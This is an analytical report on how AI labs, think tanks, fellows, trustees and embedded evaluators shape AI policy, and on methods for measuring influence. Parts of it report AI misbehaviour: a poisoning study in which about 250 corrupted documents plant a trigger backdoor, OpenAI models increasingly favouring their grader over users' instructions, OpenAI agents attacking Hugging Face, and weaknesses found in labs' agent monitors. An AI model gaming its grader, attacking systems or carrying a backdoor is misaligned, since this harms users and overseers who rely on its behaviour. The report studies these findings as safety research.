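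Several Horizon fellows worked for senators who were writing AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI, and each of the three had a fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a licensing scheme for AI companies, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows were at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on two congressional committees, and at think tanks including RAND and CSET.

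Politico also found signs that fellows did substantive work. An Open Philanthropy web page listed drafting legislation and educating members of Congress among their tasks. At least two fellows joined senators, researchers and technology executives at a Senate meeting on AI in September 2023 that was closed to the press and public.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when asked how much of its funding still came from that organisation. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, even while Horizon's founders were consulting for it.

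The evidence on whether the programme selects fellows for their beliefs is mixed. A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon's web page no longer carried the language when Politico looked. Even without a test of belief, a programme can attract mostly people who share the founder's concerns, because they are the ones who hear about it and apply.

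The senators' offices described more limited roles than the article's headline suggests. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy. The most important case is unclear, because Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. A fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked mostly on carrying out the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip making, and the committee later hired that person full-time. A fellow who wants such a job may depend more on the host office than on the sponsor.

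### What a sponsored fellow may work on

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a non-profit pay people who work in government, according to Politico. Fellows who join an executive agency under the Act are subject to section 208, like regular employees, so a fellow at the Pentagon may not work on a matter that affects the finances of their employer, Horizon.

That protection does not address what worries Horizon's critics. Horizon has almost nothing to gain financially from a rule on AI models. Its founding donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, held shares in Anthropic, but section 208 covers the employer's finances, not its donors' investments. The section also does not apply to congressional staff, whose conduct the House and Senate regulate themselves.

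Tim Stretton of POGO wanted a much wider rule. He told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft bills or advise legislators on subjects from which their backers could gain. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He thought paying them through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the link to Open Philanthropy.

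Stretton's rule would be hard to apply to Horizon alone. Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund technology fellows in Congress. Hardly anyone pays for an AI fellowship without some interest in AI policy, so the rule would keep most AI fellows away from the subject they know. Zwetsloot preferred permanent government experts, who would make programmes like his unnecessary. Skaggs's demand is easier to meet and addresses a real problem, since senators can allow for a fellow's background only if they know it.

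Politico established that people paid by one donor's network worked in offices that were writing AI policy. It did not compare a bill before and after a fellow worked on it, so the article is good evidence of access but weak evidence of influence. Access still matters, because a fellow can decide which experts a busy senator hears from, and nobody outside the office will see this.

### What Anthropic's trust controls

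Think-tank leaders have also taken seats in a lab's governance, most prominently on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company announced in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues from economics that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harms it causes them, but the general public cannot. The founders expected AI to bring unusually large harms and benefits to people outside the bargain, so they wanted directors who answered to someone besides investors.

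The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the trust's lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes how this power grew in stages, from one director out of five to a majority. By October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, one of which was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who had gone through the company's charter.

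Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. Anthropic must warn them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. They can ask for information they reasonably need, though Morley and colleagues note that the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. Trustees so learn things about an AI lab that an ordinary think-tank researcher would not.

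The trust's power to act against the founders' wishes is disputed. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, on terms Anthropic had not published. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described those terms as undisclosed.

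Four days later the company filed for its stock-market listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the trust generally elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders get 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left.

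So the trust has substantial formal power but would struggle to use it against united founders. Choosing four directors still matters in ordinary times, because the board hires and oversees the chief executive.

### The think-tank leaders on the trust

Four people have sat on the trust while holding a post at a think tank.

| Trustee | Think-tank post | On the trust | Public statements about conflicts |
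|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | President of RAND | September–December 2023 | RAND said it had reviewed the seat for conflicts of interest; he left to avoid possible ones |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of CNAS | From June 2025 | Anthropic said trustees have no financial stake; its announcement did not mention recusal |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment until July 2026 | January–August 2026 | Anthropic said trustees have no financial stake; its announcement did not mention recusal |
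| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished fellow at Brookings | From July 2026 | Anthropic said trustees hold no equity |

Matheny's short term as a trustee is the most informative case. In October 2023 a RAND spokesman defended the seat to Politico, calling him a "financially disinterested trustee". Two months later Matheny stepped down, citing possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Trustees hold no shares, so his stated reason implies that a duty to an AI lab can create a conflict even when no money is involved, which is a broader view than the spokesman's. He may also have wanted to end the bad publicity.

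Paul Christiano, another founding trustee, ran a non-profit that studied AI safety. He stepped down as a trustee in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body that tested models from Anthropic and other labs. Leaving avoided the conflict of interest of holding both roles, but he still joined the government with close knowledge of one of the companies his office would test.

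The appointments of 2025 and 2026, by contrast, included people who were running think tanks. Fontaine joined the trust a day after Anthropic announced AI models for US national security work (Wiggers, 2025, *Anthropic appoints a national security expert to its governing trust*). When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment in January 2026, two trustees left (Anthropic, 2026). Until Bernanke arrived in July, the trust had three members, two of whom led think tanks that advise governments on AI.

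When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, and later Cuéllar's, it ruled out a financial stake but did not make clear whether trustees receive a fee. Whether they do matters less than recusal, because even an unpaid trustee has a duty to the trust and its purpose. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's account of its own progress, ends with a commentary from the trust. One of the goals it assesses is that law should back up AI safety practices everywhere, which is a policy position as well as a company aim.

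Donors have had such seats too. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors, according to Politico. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company, but Muehlhauser was helping to direct a lab while his employer funded research on how governments should regulate it.

### The case for and against these seats

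Anthropic has a strong reason to want trustees like Fontaine. He has worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress, and few directors chosen by investors would know as much about how governments might use or misuse a powerful model. Trustees with full-time jobs elsewhere also don't depend on Anthropic for a living, which makes it easier for them to oppose the founders or resign. A trustee's post at a think tank therefore arguably makes the trust more independent.

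The public could also benefit. If an AI lab is going to exist, it is better for some of the people who choose its board to own no shares in it and to have long experience in public service. A think tank whose head has seen how a lab makes decisions may also give officials more realistic advice, although it could make only limited use of confidential information in published research.

CNAS's link to Anthropic is a problem because CNAS publishes on military AI and chip export controls, and in 2026 Anthropic was in open conflict with the US government over closely related questions. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic's technology after a dispute about limits on its military use, and the company challenged the decision in court. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration also temporarily stopped Anthropic from selling its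 most capable models to foreigners. A CNAS paper on either dispute would come from an institute that takes money from the Pentagon and whose chief executive helps choose most of Anthropic's board.

Recusal would solve only part of this. Fontaine could decline to read a draft about Anthropic, but the researchers writing it would still know that he runs their institute, and might censor themselves as they might when writing about a donor. CNAS told Politico in 2023 that it takes no institutional positions on policy. This lets its researchers disagree with their chief executive, and probably lowers the risk of self-censorship.

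Federal law does little to address these conflicts of interest. Section 208 binds officials, not the heads of private think tanks. A charity must tell the IRS whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but federal tax law does not require it to have one. The House goes a little further: under its rules, it asks witnesses from outside government whether they hold a fiduciary role in an organisation with an interest in the hearing. Legislators therefore learn about the role of a trustee who testifies, but the rules do not require disclosure to people who read the think tank's reports.

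The arguments for outside trustees are good, but they do not require a trustee who runs a think tank working on AI policy. Bernanke brings a former central banker's experience to the trust, and he does not manage the other scholars at Brookings. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026, had advised one of the university's faculties on AI and helped it get access to Anthropic's models. Less than three weeks before his appointment became public, Harvard announced that he was leaving that post, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He kept a seat on the faculty's AI committee, so the separation was incomplete, but he no longer held the leading role. On balance, a think tank's sitting chief executive is the wrong person for the job, for roughly the reason Matheny gave.

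### From trustee to executive

In January 2026 Cuéllar planned to leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford University. On 4 August Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, a job that includes managing its relations with the US government. He left the trust to take the job. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar's seat was still empty in late October.

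The company had obvious reasons to hire Cuéllar, who had been a White House aide under Barack Obama and a justice of California's Supreme Court, and had co-led a study that informed the state's AI safety law. He also had conservative friends. Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, told Dastin that the two had held bipartisan lunch discussions for years and that Cuéllar would be open-minded towards the Trump administration. Such contacts are valuable to a lab in a dispute with a Republican government.

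No federal cooling-off rule applied, because he had not come from an executive agency or Congress. There is no evidence that he sought the job while he led Carnegie, or that the prospect affected anything Carnegie published. But Anthropic calls its trustees financially disinterested because they own no shares, and that definition leaves out a future salary. A trustee who hopes to work for the company could hurt their chances by opposing its management.

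## Research partnerships: what labs and think tanks exchange

A lab can also work with outside researchers through a research partnership, without hiring them or giving them a role in its governance. The lab supplies things researchers cannot easily get elsewhere, such as access to unreleased models, internal data, staff time or free credits. The researchers supply credibility with officials and knowledge that the lab lacks, for example about propaganda or espionage.

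The terms of the exchange determine who controls the result. A lab that chooses the question can avoid awkward ones. If it sees drafts, it can prepare a reply or press the authors to soften a sentence. With a right to delete material, it can remove the evidence for a conclusion but leave the conclusion in, and with a right to delay publication, it can hold back a finding until officials have made their decision. If the lab owns the data and keeps the underlying records on its own computers, nobody else can check the analysis later.

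Joint policy reports rarely state the terms on which labs grant access. Outside evaluators such as METR have recently begun to publish theirs, and these are the best evidence of what labs ask for in return.

### Joint reports and their later use

In October 2021, OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university centre that studied online manipulation, brought together 30 specialists in disinformation, machine learning and policy. The resulting report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* by Goldstein, Sastry, Musser and colleagues, came out in January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's release. Two of its six authors worked at OpenAI.

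The authors considered how language models might change who runs propaganda campaigns, how they run them and what they publish. They concluded that the models would make campaigns cheaper and could make them more persuasive. They then assessed the feasibility, side effects and likely impact of countermeasures at four stages, from the building of a model to the forming of a reader's belief, and found no single remedy.

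Some of the options would have restricted OpenAI, such as tighter limits on what customers may do with its models, while others suited its business. For example, a norm against releasing powerful models openly would have burdened OpenAI's open competitors more than OpenAI, which already kept its best models private and sold access to them. The paper set out the drawbacks of each option, so a reader could reject the norm against open release and still use the rest.

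The report's effect on government is hard to trace. Since 2024 OpenAI has regularly published accounts of influence campaigns it finds among its own users, but it might have done so without the report. Goldstein later tested the report's main worry using OpenAI's GPT-3, without a partnership with the company or a co-author from it. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), he and his colleagues showed Americans either real foreign propaganda or articles that GPT-3 had written on the same themes, and found the two almost equally persuasive.

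RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, has a clearer record of use. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. The researchers interviewed security specialists, including people at AI labs, and identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights. They defined five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The researchers thought labs would need government help to reach SL5.

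Labs and officials soon began using this scale. Google DeepMind tied the security recommendations in its February 2025 safety framework to RAND's levels, and the March 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI used SL3 as a benchmark. Adopting one of RAND's categories is better evidence of use than an ordinary citation, but it does not show that any lab became harder to steal from.

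The authors had connections to the labs. Lahav co-founded Pattern Labs, later renamed Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic. RAND also published an interim version in October 2023, while its president still sat on Anthropic's trust. The recommendations would nonetheless burden labs considerably, since they strictly limit which employees can access the weights. They also strengthen the case for keeping weights secret, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their leading models.

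In October 2025 Anthropic published a joint experiment with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues trained models of four sizes on data that included corrupted documents. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The test used a harmless kind of sabotage, and the largest model was small by the standards of 2025.

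A government institute had helped to write the study, so its finding could reach officials without an intermediary. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, had already reported a worry among analysts that such institutes, which test models but have no regulatory powers, work so closely with industry that their impartiality could suffer. The poisoning study provides little evidence for or against that worry, since the weakness affected every lab and revealing it did Anthropic little harm.

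Publishing findings that are awkward for the lab is a better test of independence. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has published several such findings with OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work in which, as training went on, OpenAI's models increasingly favoured what they thought their grader wanted over users' instructions.

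### The agreements for embedded evaluators

Early evaluators had much weaker terms. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found and asked people not to call the work an audit. A lab can thus gain credibility from an outside evaluator that could not have warned anyone else about problems.

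By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further and embed evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Altman's promise followed the disclosure of details about how OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

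Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun work and would publish their results. The company gave six of them equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions, which it describes as narrow.

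A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four partners. The last two study how models work and behave. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
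|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | "Employee-like", in Anthropic's words | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Lab's power over the report | May require redactions; no veto | May request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Sees the report first; may request redactions of non-public information |
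| What the evaluator may reveal about limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions, or OpenAI's refusal to confirm a statement, limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI has two controls on publication besides deleting secrets. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This excludes an important subject, because a lab's newest models may do harm inside the company long before customers can use them. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear its complaints about access or redactions.

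OpenAI also wants labs to have a chance to fix problems before evaluators disclose them, under principles it published in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit at once. It is harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its users, which may have no quick fix and which officials may need to know about. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes roughly this distinction. It commits Transluce to giving developers advance warning of security vulnerabilities, as is customary in that field, and puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

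Critics said OpenAI's programme was much narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four partners seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

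Goodfire's role is different again because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked more like contract work than independent assessment. He welcomed the programme as a whole because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November, is the fullest test so far of a lab's redaction rights. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have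 been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can therefore see little of the basis for the assessment's findings. Anthropic described the deletions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason, and someone who fears a race between labs might want the same deletions. But a company that only wanted to protect a commercial lead would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains which deletion.

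A right to remove anything non-public is not narrow. METR began the study two months before Anthropic announced the embedding arrangement, so older terms may have applied. Later reports will show whether Anthropic uses this power more sparingly. METR did keep one important right, to tell readers about the redactions and how they affected its findings. It printed a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

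Anthropic had made METR's report possible and censored parts of it, but the conclusions were still uncomfortable for the company. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Within two weeks, NPR reported that METR's work on Anthropic had raised concern about how close labs were to automating their own research, and that some people in the field were calling for new regulation.

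### Can a report that needs a lab's access be independent of it?

One argument for giving outsiders access to labs is that it provides evidence they cannot get any other way. For a long time, evaluators tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development, and that much of the danger depends on a company's procedures as well as its models. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outside researchers found new weaknesses in the systems the labs use to monitor their own AI agents.

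Access has not stopped METR from criticising the companies that grant it. A review METR published in May 2026 found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and METR expected the company to revise its public report (METR 2026). The labs have little financial leverage over METR, which is funded by donations, although companies give it free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Transluce has likewise refused payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

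One objection to these partnerships is that a lab can withdraw access as easily as it gave it. Gyges (2026) answers the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, with an unqualified no. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can send its evaluators away, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close socially to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre where some lab staff also have desks. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit.

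Gyges is right about authority, but his argument is weaker on honesty. METR's reports contain findings that Anthropic would presumably have preferred not to read, and an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would have left them out. But dependence on access may make evaluators more cautious over time. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access, which OpenAI will decide whether to grant. Transluce therefore has the same reason for caution as a think tank awaiting the renewal of a grant. The think tank can look for another donor, but Transluce can't get OpenAI's internal data elsewhere.

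Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, raises a different problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Unlike financial auditors, people assessing whether an AI system might try to escape human control have no settled method yet, so they rely heavily on judgement. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop standards if outsiders have to take these judgements on trust, as heavy redaction largely forces them to do.

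A report of this kind can therefore be independent in its conclusions while depending on the lab for its evidence. In the November study, METR drew its own conclusions, but Anthropic decided how much of the reasoning anyone else could check. Officials who use the study have to rely on METR's reputation more than they rely on RAND's when they read its list of 38 attack routes, which a security engineer can examine line by line. Think tanks that work with confidential lab data could at least disclose, as the evaluators do, what they asked for, what the lab refused and what it deleted.

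Evaluators with commercial interests will find it harder to show that they are independent. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as another embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has more to lose than METR if its findings discourage them from doing so. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

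## Influence: what it means and how it can be measured

A think tank has influence when officials decide something differently because of its work. Nobody can observe what they would have decided without it, so researchers have to infer influence from documents, dates and people's accounts. They can easily mistake access, visibility or agreement for influence.

Access means officials hear from the think tank, as senators did from the Horizon fellows in their offices. Visibility means people notice the work, for example when a newspaper quotes it or a committee cites it. Agreement means the decision matches the advice. A think tank can have all three and still make no difference, because officials who have made up their minds often look for experts to support them.

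Influence can also exist without these signs. An institute that opposes any ban may persuade an agency to narrow one, even though the final rule still goes against the institute's advice. The licensing plan that Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated privately could have shaped a bill without the public learning of it.

The difference a think tank makes may be small. Few can determine whether a government acts on AI at all, but one might bring a decision forward by a year, change a threshold or persuade officials to drop an option. Stopping a bill is also influence, but it is harder to detect because there is no final text to examine.

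The definition is awkward when several institutes give the same advice. Suppose four institutes recommend the same control and any one of them could have persuaded the government. The decision would have been the same if one had stayed silent, so none of them made a difference alone, although together they did. This could easily happen in AI policy, where Open Philanthropy has funded CSET, CNAS and RAND at the same time. It then makes more sense to ask whether the group, or its common funder, changed the decision.

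### Problems, proposals and political openings

Much of a think tank's possible influence comes before any official drafts a rule, through agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and options officials consider. The best-known account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, Kingdon described three largely independent streams of activity. The first is problems competing for officials' attention. The second is proposals that people inside and outside government have developed, sometimes for problems that nobody in power yet cares about. The third is politics, including elections, public opinion and pressure from interest groups.

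An issue reaches the agenda when problems, policy proposals and politics come together during a brief opening, which Kingdon called a policy window. This rarely happens by itself. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who spend time and money connecting their preferred proposal to a newly urgent problem.

Officials' attention moves quickly, so there may be no time to design a solution after a problem becomes prominent. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that people may need to prepare solutions in advance, and note that most windows of opportunity close before major change happens. Think tanks are well suited to preparing solutions because they can pay someone to develop a proposal for years while nobody in government is asking for it.

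Early American AI policy helps explain why some proposals get further than others. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applied Kingdon's framework to 63 federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. The documents discussed ethics a great deal in general terms but seldom turned it into specific policies. Schiff tentatively explains this with Kingdon's view that specialists discard ideas that seem impractical or unacceptable. Privacy seemed to have technical remedies, so it attracted fairly concrete proposals, while reducing inequality might have conflicted with the goal of rapid innovation. Most of the events and statistics in the documents concerned economic benefits and rivalry between countries, so a think tank with a proposal about competition with China probably had an easier start than one with a proposal about inequality.

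Elections can open a policy window on a date known in advance. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advised people who wanted AI legislation to prepare for the period right after the 2026 midterm elections and to pass something before the primaries closed the window. If he is right, groups needed to begin drafting before election day.

Kingdon's framework is popular partly because it is flexible, but its flexibility is also its main weakness. DeLeo and colleagues quote an earlier review that found researchers using the same terms without shared definitions. In hindsight, almost any new law can look like the result of an open policy window. But the framework does separate whether a government acts from which remedy it chooses, two questions that claims of influence often combine. A think tank with a proposal ready may determine the remedy even if it had no effect on the decision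 to act.

### Four tests of influence

Process tracing is a way to test a causal claim by following documents, dates and people step by step from proposal to decision. Researchers can use four tests to compare cases.

| Test | Supporting evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: the proposal came first | A dated paper or memo that is older than the government's first draft | Officials may have discussed the idea privately for years |
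| Receipt: officials demonstrably received the proposal | Emails, calendars, testimony or a citation in the rule | Officials receive far more advice than they use |
| Detail: the final text follows the proposal in details that others did not propose | An unusual threshold, definition or exemption that appears in both | Both texts may draw on the same older source |
| Rivals: other possible causes are weaker | Drafts that changed after the advice arrived, with no law or lobbying campaign pushing the same way | Secret information, such as an intelligence report, may have mattered more |

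A proposal can influence a decision only if it reaches officials before they decide, either directly or through someone else who passes on the idea. Many proposals meet this requirement and still have no effect. The relevant dates are also harder to find than they seem, because an agency may settle the main questions months before it publishes a rule, and a think tank may show officials a draft long before it publishes a paper.

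Shared details are better evidence of influence than shared general ideas. Many people could independently suggest restricting chip exports, but few would choose the same unusual numerical limit by chance. A proposal whose details differ from the government's text may still have influenced the policy, since government lawyers rewrite what they borrow, and a think tank may have put a subject on the agenda without affecting the text.

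The comparison with rival causes takes the most work and comes closest to the definition of influence. The best evidence is a change in the officials' own position, such as a difference between internal drafts written before and after a briefing. Without such documents, a researcher has to consider what else was pushing them in the same direction, including acts of Congress, companies, allied governments, other think tanks and the officials' existing views.

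Influence is harder to measure when staff move between think tanks and government. If someone who wrote a proposal joins the government, officials have certainly received it, but if the administration already wanted the policy, the paper may mainly have helped its author get hired.

The same tests apply to a think tank that wants to stop a rule. In that case, the text to examine is an amendment, a veto message or a withdrawn draft.

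### An invented example

In March, an imaginary think tank, the Larch Institute, publishes a paper recommending that AI labs report serious accidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours and that the department make every report public. In April, the authors brief two of the department's officials, whose calendars record the meeting. In November, the department issues a rule requiring labs to report serious accidents.

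Larch passes the tests of timing and receipt. But a trade association had asked for the rule's 15-day deadline for labs to report, the confidentiality of those reports, and the exemption for small companies. The rule and Larch's paper share only the general idea of reporting accidents, which a dozen other groups had also proposed. Congress had also passed a law the year before that ordered the department to write such a rule by December. The department would almost certainly have issued the same rule without Larch.

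Larch could still truthfully tell its donors that it called for accident reporting eight months before the government required it, and that it briefed the officials responsible. To support a claim of influence, it would need different evidence. If the department's early April draft had kept the reports confidential, its May draft had made them public, and nobody else had asked for publication, the briefing would be the most likely cause of the change.

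### Evidence from public comments

Some researchers have looked for influence across thousands of decisions. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite written comments and consider them before issuing the final version. This leaves a public record of what each group asked for, which researchers can compare with what the agency did.

The largest study of AI comments, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, is about the evidence that groups supply. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 federal dockets about AI, each the file for one proposed rule or request for information. They removed duplicates, form letters and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

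Tran and colleagues examined a common concern that companies gain control over regulators by supplying more technical information than anyone else. In public comments of equal length, civil society organisations cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities cited 2.4 times as many. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited 1.7 times as many. These findings are evidence against the concern in the case of public comments, though companies have other ways to reach officials.

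They also counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. Of these self-citations, 55 percent came from 38 commenters, made up of 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Self-citation isn't necessarily bad, since a research centre that has spent two years on a subject will naturally cite its own reports, but a regulator who reads only those reports will get a narrow view.

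Tran and colleagues go further than their data allow when they describe civil society groups as acting like honest brokers, in Pielke's sense. They base this on the many kinds of sources these groups cite, but an advocate can cite varied sources that all support the same option, and the study did not record which options the comments favoured. It also did not measure influence, because many of the dockets have not led to a rule.

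An agency's citation of a comment is often poor evidence that the comment had influence. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will hold up in court. Even when the text did change, a citation doesn't establish influence, because the agency may have changed the rule for its own reasons and then cited a comment that happened to agree.

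A citation in a final rule is therefore good evidence that the agency received a comment, but poor evidence of anything more. Comparing the wording of comments and rules comes closer to the detail test. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies, and used language models to match comments with the provisions they discussed. Agencies took wording directly from 10.8 percent of the comments matched to provisions they had modified, and from 26 percent of those matched to provisions they had added. People who checked 70 of the labels for borrowed wording confirmed 80 percent.

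These results don't contradict Love's, because Love started with comments that agencies had cited, whereas Spangher and colleagues started with provisions that agencies had changed. Neither study gives the share of all comments that made a difference. Shared wording can also have several sources, since many commenters may use the same phrase and an agency may have planned to adopt it anyway.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, come closest to showing how often a rule would have changed without any comments. They studied 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and, from 29 of them, extracted 12,243 separate obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to report. Between the proposed and final rules, the agency revised 69 percent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5 percent of the others. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within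 the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

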